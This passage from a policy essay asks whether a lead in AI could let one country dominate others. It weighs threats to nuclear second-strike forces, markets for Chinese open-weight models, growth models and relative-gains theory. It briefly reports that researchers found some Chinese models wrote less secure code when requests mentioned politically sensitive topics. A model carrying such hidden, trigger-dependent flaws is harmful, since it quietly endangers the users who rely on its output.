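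Strategists disagree about whether anything short of complete success is worth having. Most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's arsenal would be of little use, since the other 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that a state able to limit its losses can make more believable threats. In Fearon's auction, such a state can bid higher. Helping a state limit its losses is probably the most realistic way AI could weaken a rival's nuclear deterrent, though this would give the state extra leverage in some disputes, not command over its rival. Historians still argue over how much leverage nuclear superiority brought in the Cold War.

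### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other, they have tens of millions of square miles of ocean to hide in, and seawater blocks radar. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar, which may pick up a submarine's wake on the surface. But to disarm a rival, an attacker would have to find and track every submarine on patrol and strike them all at nearly the same time. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

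A country hiding its submarines can jam sensors, build quieter boats or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home, where their own sensors and ships protect them. Fearon relays a suggestion that countries could move their submarines into large lakes such as Lake Baikal and Lake Superior if they could no longer hide them in the oceans. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. However, from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. It was never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

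Missiles on trucks look more vulnerable, because AI is already good at the kind of pattern recognition needed to find them in satellite images. China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train on. The attacker would still have to find every launcher, deep inside the rival's territory, within minutes or hours. The defender can use tunnels, nets over roads and dummy launchers, or drive the real ones faster, and in a crisis it could attack the satellites. Most of these measures don't need advanced AI, so a country well behind in the race could still protect its missiles.

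### Stopping the missiles, or the order to launch them

A defence against a full Russian or Chinese attack would have to track hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish warheads from decoys, and hit the warheads in under 30 minutes. AI could predict flight paths and recognise decoys better than current software. But it would learn to recognise decoys partly from data on the rival's missile tests, and the rival could falsify that data. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

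The attacker also has other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. Fearon adds that states facing a near-perfect shield would have a strong incentive to smuggle weapons into the shielded country in advance. The defender would therefore also need nearly perfect surveillance of its coasts and borders.

Interfering with a rival's command systems could delay the order to retaliate while other weapons found its submarines and launchers. The interference would leave the warheads intact, but it would have to work for only a short time. AI is already improving quickly at finding flaws in software, and Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to affect command systems, and the hardest to assess. The attacker's malicious software would have to work the first time, on secret networks, after being tested only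 in simulation. If the rival discovered the software beforehand, it could mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack.

Nuclear states protect themselves by keeping their most important systems off outside networks and by having several separate ways to send an order. Some have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered retaliation, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation automatically. Killing a country's leaders or cutting off their communications therefore might not prevent a launch.

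### New kinds of weapon

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". In *Situational Awareness* he imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that could slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He also allows for inventions nobody can yet describe, such as a way to switch off nuclear weapons remotely. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise calls it "certainly possible" that superintelligence would produce a "wonder weapon".

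Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI could hack into a rival's command system, he replies, the rival would disconnect the system from outside networks. If AGI could then brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, Fearon admits he has no answer, but he doubts nuclear weapons would be among anyone's top five problems in such a world. He argues that if AGI can do anything at all, there is no point in discussing policy, and no government could safely be trusted with it.

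Fearon therefore asks what AGI could not do. It could not break the laws of physics, or predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by a private coin toss. It also could not forecast the outcome of very complex events for which it lacks the information, and Fearon counts a disarming strike among these. He cites the RAND scholar Edward Geist, who goes further and argues that combining all the sensor data needed for such a strike may be computationally intractable, even for a superintelligence.

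Fearon argues that AGI could undo the nuclear revolution only by making possible a disarming strike or a near-perfect defence, and he thinks both unlikely. He concludes that the first country to build AGI would have limited leverage over nuclear-armed states on anything vital to them, so the fear of coming second does not justify a panicked race or an attack on a rival.

Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They repeat a comparison of people wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that deterrence is certain to survive, but it gives no reason to think that an unknown weapon exists or that it would appear before the rival had something similar. Fearon's limits are most convincing against specific proposals, such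 as tracking submarines, where one can check what the attacker would need to know.

### Whether a large lead would change the odds

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case that AI could break deterrence. Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so adding missiles is always cheaper than stopping them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival had no such AI, the advantage would reverse. The leader could then afford radar satellites to watch the oceans, underwater drones to follow submarines and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The rival could build more silos, but each might cost it more than the leader would spend to defeat it.

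Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. That would cut the price of the $10 million interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile, so the defender would only break even. In his figures for two rocket companies, research, administration and sales make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require AI to make parts and manufacturing much cheaper. Pimpale thinks it could, since a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. He also leaves out robotics, which might cut costs further. A tenfold saving is therefore possible, but interceptors would still cost far more than the rival's decoys.

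*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers faster science instead of cheaper hardware. It supposes that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first went on patrol, sensing would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service life. This is a thought experiment, not a forecast, and putting millions of sensors in the sea would take more than knowing how to build one. But it shows why estimates such as Stefanick's 20 years may be unreliable, since they assume that science advances at roughly its normal pace.

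According to Winter-Levy, the outcome depends on how fast the leader turns AI progress into military advantage and how fast its rivals adapt. If the leader is faster, a rival's deterrent will at times be vulnerable. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, goes further and argues that a lagging state would eventually lose its power even if it had nuclear weapons. The weapons would give it time to protect its forces better, but without comparable AI it could not do so quickly enough.

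How much warning the rival gets would also matter. It would see the thousands of new satellites and interceptors needed for a giant missile shield, and would probably have years to respond. But it might not notice the leader getting better at analyzing data it already collects, so a sudden jump in the ability to find mobile missiles is more worrying than a shield. Even then, the leader would have to act on an untested capability, and Winter-Levy expects military doctrine and bureaucracy to change more slowly than the technology.

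If an AI lead did overcome these obstacles, the consequences would be as serious as Aschenbrenner fears. In a 2025 commentary for LawAI, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib write that a country able to disable everyone else's nuclear weapons could demand tribute or annex large parts of the world, though they are unsure that AGI would make this possible.

### Conventional war and the example of electricity

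A lead in AI could matter much more against countries without nuclear weapons, which is most of them, or when nuclear powers fight over places that neither would risk its cities for. Fearon accepts that the first country to use AGI well on the battlefield might seize some disputed territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. Better targeting could help China disable American forces in the Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. But on balance Fearon expects AI to favour the defence, because attackers have to cross open ground while sensors track them.

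In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a Perry World House essay, University of Pennsylvania political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) doubts that either intelligence or speed would bring easy victories. He argues that even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose, because competent enemies avoid being predictable. The Allies could have cut off the German army advancing through France in 1940 if they had recognised the plan sooner, even though Germany's victory looks like a work of genius. AGI might find the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail.

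AI's speed would help more, for example in coordinating drone swarms faster than people could respond. But Weisiger notes that in Ukraine both sides have answered drones with jamming and even nets. An army that depended on AI-controlled machines would lose large numbers of them and need factories to replace them. He expects AI to widen the gap between modern armies and backward ones, but to give a smaller advantage over an advanced army without AGI. If he is right, the coalition's easy victory over Iraq in 1991, which Aschenbrenner uses as his model, would be a poor guide to a war with China.

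How soon any of this would happen is a separate question. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) uses electricity to study how a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving and finds uses in most industries, changes armed forces. Armies and navies slowly gained searchlights, electric gun controls and, above all, better communications, rather than the electric rays of destruction people expected in the 1890s. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, but in 1914 the British navy still had only a patchy global radio network. The US Navy took 15 years to adopt radio fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

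Armed forces also needed a civilian electrical industry. Russia pioneered radio jamming in 1904, but its civilian industry was weak. When it fought Germany at Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones. The Germans had access to detailed Russian communications and marching orders, and captured 100,000 men. To check whether Russia was simply bad at adopting new technology, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which needed a much narrower set of skills. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines.

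If AI follows the same timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. A lead of a few months would then hardly matter, but the slow pace would not necessarily help the follower. Ding and Dafoe argue that a slow transformation favours whichever armed forces can draw on the stronger civilian industry, and that a broad supply of AI engineers matters more than a few star researchers or the best model.

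Unlike electricity, AI can help with its own adoption by writing software, planning logistics and designing new equipment. Ding and Dafoe themselves name autonomy as a way in which AI differs from electricity, and they cite evidence that the delay before a new technology raises productivity has been getting shorter. AI may well reduce that delay from decades to years where the obstacle is a shortage of expertise, but it would do less about officers who resist change. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that assimilation matters more than the technology, and compared armed forces that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

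The electricity case is also less relevant to nuclear deterrence than to conventional war. A system for finding missile launchers is a narrow tool with one main user, more like the submarine than like electricity. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. A government could therefore have a dangerous new way to find nuclear weapons long before AI had transformed the rest of its forces.

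### When leaders believe that deterrence is failing

A rival may doubt an advantage that a state has, or believe in one that it lacks. A state can use an advantage to coerce a rival only if the rival knows about it. But if a government proved that it could track China's submarines, it would give China a reason to change how it hides them. A secret ability to find weapons is therefore more useful for a surprise attack than for the steady compellence that dominance requires.

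A false belief about what AI can do can be dangerous even if it gives no one an advantage. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in the Perry World House volume that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed, even on incomplete information, that a rival was close to an AI able to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Fearon thinks a planned attack is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to shoot. Rendall and colleagues agree that unjustified fears could make states quick to attack. Weisiger thinks military AI will be destabilising only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about its immediate effects.

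The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* claims that the first country to build AGI would gain so much that the logic of mutual assured destruction "dissolves". A defence ministry that believed this would start preparing at once. It could build more warheads, plan to launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack, or let junior commanders launch if they lost contact with the government. Winter-Levy points out that some of these measures protect a deterrent but also make an accident more likely. Pimpale expects states to act this way before anyone has finished building the AI systems they fear.

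Horowitz (2026) tentatively concludes, from limited experience, that nuclear states seem less likely to build AI into their forces in ways that risk escalation at machine speed when they are more confident that they can retaliate. If he is right, the United States has a reason to want China to trust its own submarines, particularly if it hopes China will keep the promise, reported by Bessent, to involve humans in military decisions that use AI. An American effort to make those submarines easy to find would work against that promise even if it failed.

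## Whether an AI lead could bring lasting economic dominance

A country that led in AI might try to dominate its rivals through its economy, since a nuclear arsenal can deter an invasion but cannot stop another country from selling better products or growing faster. Economic dominance could mean that the country's AI companies hold the world market for AI, or that its whole economy outgrows everyone else's. In 2007 Finland had something like the first without the second. Nokia sold more than a third of the world's mobile phones, while Finland produced well under 1 per cent of the world's output. Six years later Nokia agreed to sell its struggling phone business to Microsoft.

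### Chinese models in American companies

American companies do not hold the whole market for AI models even at home. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into why American businesses use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own servers. The committees found that businesses chose these models mainly because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models, and that no American open-weight model could match them on both price and performance.

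IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes what three companies told the investigators. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built the flagship model of its coding tool, Cursor, on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the base model.

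The size of China's share depends on whether one counts downloads, usage or revenue. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises part of the committees' report. But some downloaded models may never be used. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60 per cent of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This probably overstates the Chinese share of usage, because OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models and misses companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. However, it also misses companies that run downloaded models themselves, which makes the Chinese share look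 smaller. By revenue, the Chinese share at Airbnb and DoorDash is zero, since neither has paid a Chinese developer anything.

Much of the appeal of Chinese models is their price. In July 2026 about 750,000 words of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3, $4.40 from Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). But a lower price per word can be misleading, because one model may need far more words than another to finish the same job. By December an American model was beating a Chinese one on cost per task. Many companies also mix models. Cursor estimated that building a web browser would cost just over $10,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone, but $1,339 with the work split between its own Composer model and one of Anthropic's.

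Competition is just as fierce inside China. *The Price of Intelligence* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Chinese developers cut some prices by as much as 99 per cent in six months, though at least one is now trying to charge frontier prices. A company that dominated its market could raise prices without losing many customers, and hardly any seller of AI models seemed able to do that in 2026.

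### What could keep customers from leaving

A company can keep its market lead after its product is no longer the best if customers have another reason to stay. One reason is a network effect, which makes a product more useful to each customer as others join. Telephones have strong network effects, but a hotel's chatbot does not improve when a bank starts using the same model.

AI may have an indirect network effect, because use produces data that developers can learn from. A US congressional advisory body found that China's use of AI in factories, logistics and robotics generates real-world data that improves its models, according to *China's Open-Source AI Dominates Global Downloads, Threatens US Leadership*. This could give China a lasting advantage in industrial AI. But developers can learn only from data they can see, so Alibaba presumably learns little from a copy of Qwen that Airbnb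 runs on American servers. China gains users abroad by giving its models away, but its developers don't see much of the data those users produce.

Switching between AI models is easy for now. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though one embedded in a larger system would take up to six months. ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) reports that Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, moved many of his daily tasks to Kimi K3 within days of its release. He could presumably leave it as quickly. Switching may become harder as companies give AI agents access to their accounts and let them build up months of working knowledge. Customers seem to anticipate this. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* reports that organisations want assurance that they won't be locked into a single provider, although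 Nvidia has an interest in promoting open models because it sells the chips that run them.

Economies of scale help American companies more than Chinese ones. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a company with more customers can spread the cost more thinly or spend more on the next model. In 2025 the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI and their Chinese counterparts less than $40 billion, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*. But once a developer releases a model's weights, any company with servers can offer that model for little more than the cost of running it, which limits what anyone can charge for a slightly better one. Chinese developers can also sell at a loss for as long as state investors and subsidised compute support them.

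Control of chips is probably the most durable advantage. Demand for Kimi K3 was so great that Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers, which suggests that it lacked the compute to serve them. Yet a shortage of chips did not stop Moonshot from building the model. Gordon (2026) reported in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that the model's release cast doubt on the idea that American companies could stay ahead by outspending China on compute, and that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. An August 2026 article in Just Security concludes that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads. That judgement looks too strong now, because the best American models widened their lead again in the autumn.

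The United States could also lose the market for routine work but keep the market for the hardest tasks. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina, told the Associated Press that more than 90 per cent of people do not need Anthropic's best models, only "something good enough". This may be true of writing sales emails, but it would be less true if only the best models could design drugs or run a company. The lead in models is therefore likely to bring lasting market power only if it grows.

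### The arithmetic of outgrowing the world

Even a monopoly on AI models would not by itself make a country's economy dominant, because models are a small part of world output. The larger claim is that AI would make everything else in the leading country grow faster too. Suppose that the country starts with a share *s* of world output and grows at a rate *g* while the others grow at *h*. After *t* years, the ratio of its output to everyone else's is

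*R* = [*s*/(1 − *s*)] × [(1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*)]^*t*,

and its share of world output is *R*/(1 + *R*). For a country that starts with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, while the others grow at 3 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Years | Share if it grows at 10% a year | Share if it grows at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 32% | 52% |
| 10 | 39% | 77% |
| 20 | 55% | 97% |
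| 30 | 71% | 99.7% |

Growing at 10 per cent a year, the country would need about 17 years to produce half the world's output. At 30 per cent, it would need less than five. China grew at close to 10 per cent a year for three decades after 1980, but mostly by adopting technology that others had invented. No large economy has grown that fast for so long at the technological frontier, and none has come near 30 per cent.

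The table assumes that the leader's boom does not raise growth in other countries. In practice, a booming country buys more from its trading partners. If trade raised the others' growth from 3 to 6 per cent, a leader growing at 10 per cent would need about 30 years to reach half of world output. Imitation matters even more. If the leader grew at 30 per cent and the others matched that rate after five years, the leader's share of world output would stop rising at 52 per cent.

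### Forethought's argument

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes the most careful case that one country could pull far ahead of the others, though it describes itself as speculative. Today a country can use its output to build more machines but not to make more workers. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, a country could use its output to build more of them, and they would produce more output. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy got bigger. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

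If growth does work this way, a modest lead becomes a huge one. Forethought models each economy as

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is its starting size and *k* sets how strongly size raises growth. Take two economies of sizes 25 and 20, and let *k* be 0.001, so that they start out growing at 2.5 and 2 per cent a year. After 30 years they have reached 100 and 50. After 38 years they have reached 500 and 83. The larger one would become infinite in year 40, so the equation must stop applying before then, and the outcome depends on how long it holds.

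If the United States had 25 per cent of world output and the other countries traded freely among themselves, they would form an economy three times its size and would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Forethought thinks the United States might get there, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. (A 25 per cent share can't grow eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight gives a share of 73 per cent.) The comparison is generous, because Britain started from a very small share and never came close to producing half the world's output.

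The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so they could try to outgrow the rest of the world together. But an ally might worry that if countries with 51 per cent of output can leave the other 49 per cent behind, a group holding 26 of those 51 points could later do the same to the allies holding the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome this fear.

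No country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to work out for itself how to build ASML's chipmaking machines. In Forethought's example, the end of trade cuts output everywhere to a third of what it was, but the United States keeps its majority share and can still extend its lead. If its economy were doubling every year, it would recover quickly. Being able to stop trading might also let it demand better terms without actually stopping.

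Forethought finds imitation the most convincing objection. American AI would be most valuable in combination with factories, raw materials and workers, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI system might, for example, teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots. Those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell the AI, the German factory might keep most of the profit. To prevent this, Washington would have to stop American companies from making some of their most profitable sales, and they could lose those customers to China.

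A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks would become rare once AI systems, rather than people, held the important knowledge. That might protect the design of the next model, but a buyer could still take a robot apart to see how it works. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent imitation. It thinks such an effort would most likely come from a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's chip controls against authoritarian countries.

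A country might also make a temporary lead permanent by expanding into space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would be hard to catch even after its technology had spread. But a country with 60 per cent of world output might be able to claim only 60 per cent of the solar system, in which case expansion would preserve its share without increasing it.

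### Invention and adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote the study of electricity and armed forces, argues that the country that spreads general-purpose technologies through the most industries gains the most. As with the military uses of electricity, this takes decades and needs a broad supply of engineers. An older theory holds that a country rises by creating a new industry and earning monopoly profits from it while its lead lasts. Ding thinks general-purpose technologies matter more, and he doubts that inventing a technology is what makes a country rise.

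One of Ding's cases is the period from about 1870 to 1914. Germany led the world in chemistry, and by the end of the period its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes. But the United States overtook Britain as the most productive economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, whose use American manufacturers extended from guns to sewing machines and bicycles, and to the American colleges that trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. Dyes were too small an industry to transform Germany's economy. The United States also had a huge home market and plentiful natural resources, so this one case doesn't show how much of its rise came from adoption.

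If Ding is right, the House committees' report describes something of an American success, because Airbnb made its customer service department more productive with a model that Alibaba developed, without paying Alibaba for it. Microsoft (2026) takes a similar view in a letter on open-weight models, arguing that American leadership will depend more on whether AI "diffuses into every sector" than on any one frontier model. Microsoft sells the cloud services that such diffusion would need, which gives it a commercial interest in the argument but does not make the argument wrong.

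AI that could do most work might break Ding's pattern by taking the engineers' place. It could study a factory, redesign the production line and train the staff, and a company could run a thousand copies as soon as it had the chips. The scarce resource would then be compute, in which the United States has a large lead over China.

This objection is strong for office work, where AI could take over a task without anyone having to build anything. It is weaker for a steelworks, which would still need new machines, permits and managers willing to close the old line. And if AI made adoption easy, it would do so for every country with access to it. The leader would benefit most only if it kept its AI from other countries or had far more compute to run it on.

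### When a rival's growth is a loss

Countries can get richer even as their share of world output falls. In the example of a leader that grows at 10 per cent for 20 years, everyone else's share falls from 75 to 45 per cent, but their output rises by about 80 per cent. They may also get cheaper medicines and software from the leader. A study by Stanford researchers suggests that affordable and reliable AI may matter more to users in poorer countries than small differences in performance, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*. Those users benefit from competition between American and Chinese suppliers whichever country wins.

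A government may still worry that a richer rival will buy more weapons, or that a foreign supplier of AI will use its customers' dependence against them. The House committees have the second worry about Chinese models, which they compare to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees argue that models could be worse, because a company can download one, adapt it and sell it under another name, so that nobody knows where it ended up.

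*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a strategy in which China gives its models away and sells the technology around them, making users dependent on China. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Chinese researchers at a state academy have written of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committee adds that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

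But the downloaded model itself gives China very little to threaten with. Alibaba cannot switch off the copy of Qwen that Airbnb runs on American servers. It could refuse to supply the next version, but DoorDash's answers suggest that most customers would move to another model within months. Hidden flaws are a more serious danger. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report. Such flaws could help a spy or saboteur, but they would not work as an open threat, because customers would remove the model as soon as they heard about them.

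American companies keep their best models on servers that they or their partners control, so Washington could order them to cut off a foreign customer overnight. The United States therefore has more of this kind of leverage than China, at least over countries that lack good models of their own. Other governments have noticed and are backing their own AI projects. An index described in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* covers 139 of these projects outside the United States and China, 50 of them to develop language models. Of the 40 that disclose their approach, 19 build on existing open-weight models, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe would only swap one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. Depending on Chinese models would be less dangerous, though, because a government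 can keep running a model that it has already downloaded.

The leverage a country gets from being able to cut off its AI customers tends to weaken with use, because customers who have seen one cut-off prepare for the next. But it would be far stronger if AI did most of a country's work. If American AI ran Germany's factories, losing access could stop much of the economy in a day. Germany would therefore have good reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve, even a worse one, along with enough chips to run it.

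## What being the strongest state has been worth

If the United States overcame these obstacles and turned its lead in AI into strength that no other country could match, it would be roughly where it was in the 1990s, when it had no serious rival, or perhaps where it was in 1945, when it alone had the atomic bomb. Those positions did not give it command over the other great powers, but they were worth something, and scholars have argued for decades about how much.

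### Jervis and Huntington on whether primacy matters

In 1993, with the Soviet Union gone, the journal *International Security* printed two opposed essays on whether the United States should still try to stay first. Robert Jervis (1993), in *International Primacy*, borrowed his subtitle from gamblers and asked whether the game was worth the candle. Great powers had always struggled for position, he wrote, so until then the question had not been worth asking. His argument runs roughly as follows:

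1. States have needed primacy mainly because another great power might attack or coerce them.
2. The leading states no longer expect to fight one another.
3. Where nobody expects a war, another country's growing wealth is not a threat.
4. The other benefits of being first are too small to justify much effort.

Therefore striving for primacy is no longer worth its cost.

Samuel Huntington (1993), in *Why International Primacy Matters*, thought the answer so obvious that he wondered why someone as perceptive as Jervis had raised the question. His case has different premises:

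1. States that have stopped fighting still compete over jobs, markets, technology and the rules they all live by.
2. The more powerful state gets its way more often in these contests.
3. Economic strength counts for more as war becomes less likely.
4. A world shaped mainly by the United States is safer, richer and freer than the likely alternatives.

Therefore American primacy is worth keeping, for Americans and for others.

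The two men could agree that primacy helps in a war, but they disagreed about how much is at stake in peacetime. Huntington's fourth premise is a judgement that a Chinese official would reject, so although it can justify an American policy, it gives China no reason to accept second place.

Jervis's second premise is doubtful when the rival is China. In *Theories of War in an Era of Leading-Power Peace* (2002), he described the United States, Western Europe and Japan, but not China, as a security community, a group of countries among which war is unthinkable. He gave three reasons: the damage war would do, the gains from peace and the members' shared values. The first two also apply to the United States and China, since both have nuclear weapons and each has grown rich partly by trading with the other. The third mostly doesn't, and both armed forces prepare for a war over Taiwan. So by Jervis's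 reasoning, primacy over China has some value, though how much depends on whether it would help in a war that either side could make nuclear.

Japan was the case Huntington cared about most, and the hardest test of his argument. *Huntington's Shift to the Declinist Camp* (Aysha 2003) quotes him calling Japan a "major threat" to American primacy and describing an "economic cold war" between the two countries. Only a few years earlier, he had dismissed the idea that Japan could become the next dominant power, saying it lacked the size, natural resources, military strength, diplomatic ties and ideological appeal. That earlier judgement has held up better. Japan's share of world output has fallen from about 18 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 4 per cent now, mostly for domestic reasons. If this was a race, the United States won it, but it is hard to say what Americans gained.

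China meets Huntington's criteria much better than Japan did. It is large and militarily strong, though it has few allies and not many foreigners want to copy its political system. His fear therefore fits China better, but a government that had acted on it in 1993 would have worked hard to hold back an ally that was about to stagnate anyway.

By 1999 Huntington himself complained that American officials behaved as if they ruled the world unchallenged. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Superpower's Hubris*, he pointed out that other countries had become reluctant to join American sanctions. The United States lost money when it imposed them alone, and credibility when it threatened them and did nothing. This limits his second premise, because the most powerful state got its way less often when it needed other countries' help.

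### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

If two countries both gain from a deal but one gains more, is the other worse off? Jervis thought not, at least between countries that do not expect to fight. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued that states often think so, and that this is why they turn down deals that would make them richer. They care about relative gains, meaning gains judged by how they compare with a rival's and not by their size alone. He put this in a formula. If *V* is a state's own gain, *W* is its rival's gain, and *k* is how sensitive the state is to the gap, then the value it places on the outcome is

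*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*).

When *k* is zero, the state cares only about what it gets. The higher *k* is, the more it minds its rival getting more.

Here are two policies that Washington might consider, with invented numbers. A joint project on medical AI would make the United States better off by 4 and China by 6. A ban on chip exports would make the United States worse off by 1 and China by 4.

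| Policy | *V* (United States) | *W* (China) | *U* if *k* = 0.5 | *U* if *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint medical project | 4 | 6 | 3 | −2 |
| Export ban | −1 | −4 | 0.5 | 8 |

A government with a *k* of 0.5 prefers the joint project, while one with a *k* of 3 imposes the ban instead, although the ban makes both countries poorer. The preference switches when *k* passes 1. The two governments agree on every fact about the policies, so no study of the economics of chips would settle their argument.

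Grieco expected *k* to be higher against a long-standing adversary than against an ally, on security than on ordinary trade, and for a state whose power is declining. He also expected it to be higher where a state could easily convert gains in one field into strength in others. Most American officials would say that AI competition with China meets nearly all of these conditions. But Grieco thought states were defensive, more worried about falling behind than keen to pull ahead. His formula doesn't capture this, because a lead adds exactly as much to a state's utility as an equal deficit subtracts. Anyone who uses the formula to justify seeking dominance is relying on the value it gives to a lead, which is the part Grieco believed in least.

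Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, objected that using *k* assumes what needs explaining. The states in his model care only about their own long-run welfare. A rival's bigger gain today matters to them if the rival could use it to win a war later. If the winner would gain more from a war than it lost by fighting, no state can safely let a rival gain more, and cooperation breaks down. The gap matters much less when war would be ruinous even for the winner.

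All-out war between the United States and China would be about as ruinous as war can be, so Powell's argument suggests a low *k* for any advantage that would matter only in such a war. It suggests a higher *k* for an advantage in a limited fight around Taiwan. And *k* would rise sharply if AI did threaten one side's second-strike forces, because a state has to fear the gains of a rival that could win without heavy losses. The value of a lead therefore depends partly on whether second-strike forces stay secure.

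Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that the number of states also limits how much relative gains matter. Worry about them is strongest between two states of similar size and fades quickly as more states become involved. In a world of two, a deal that gives both the same amount leaves neither ahead, so a state that cares only about position has no reason to sign it. With a third state, refusing the deal can leave it worse off. If the United States turns down a deal with China and Brazil takes it instead, the United States has fallen behind Brazil and has not held China back.

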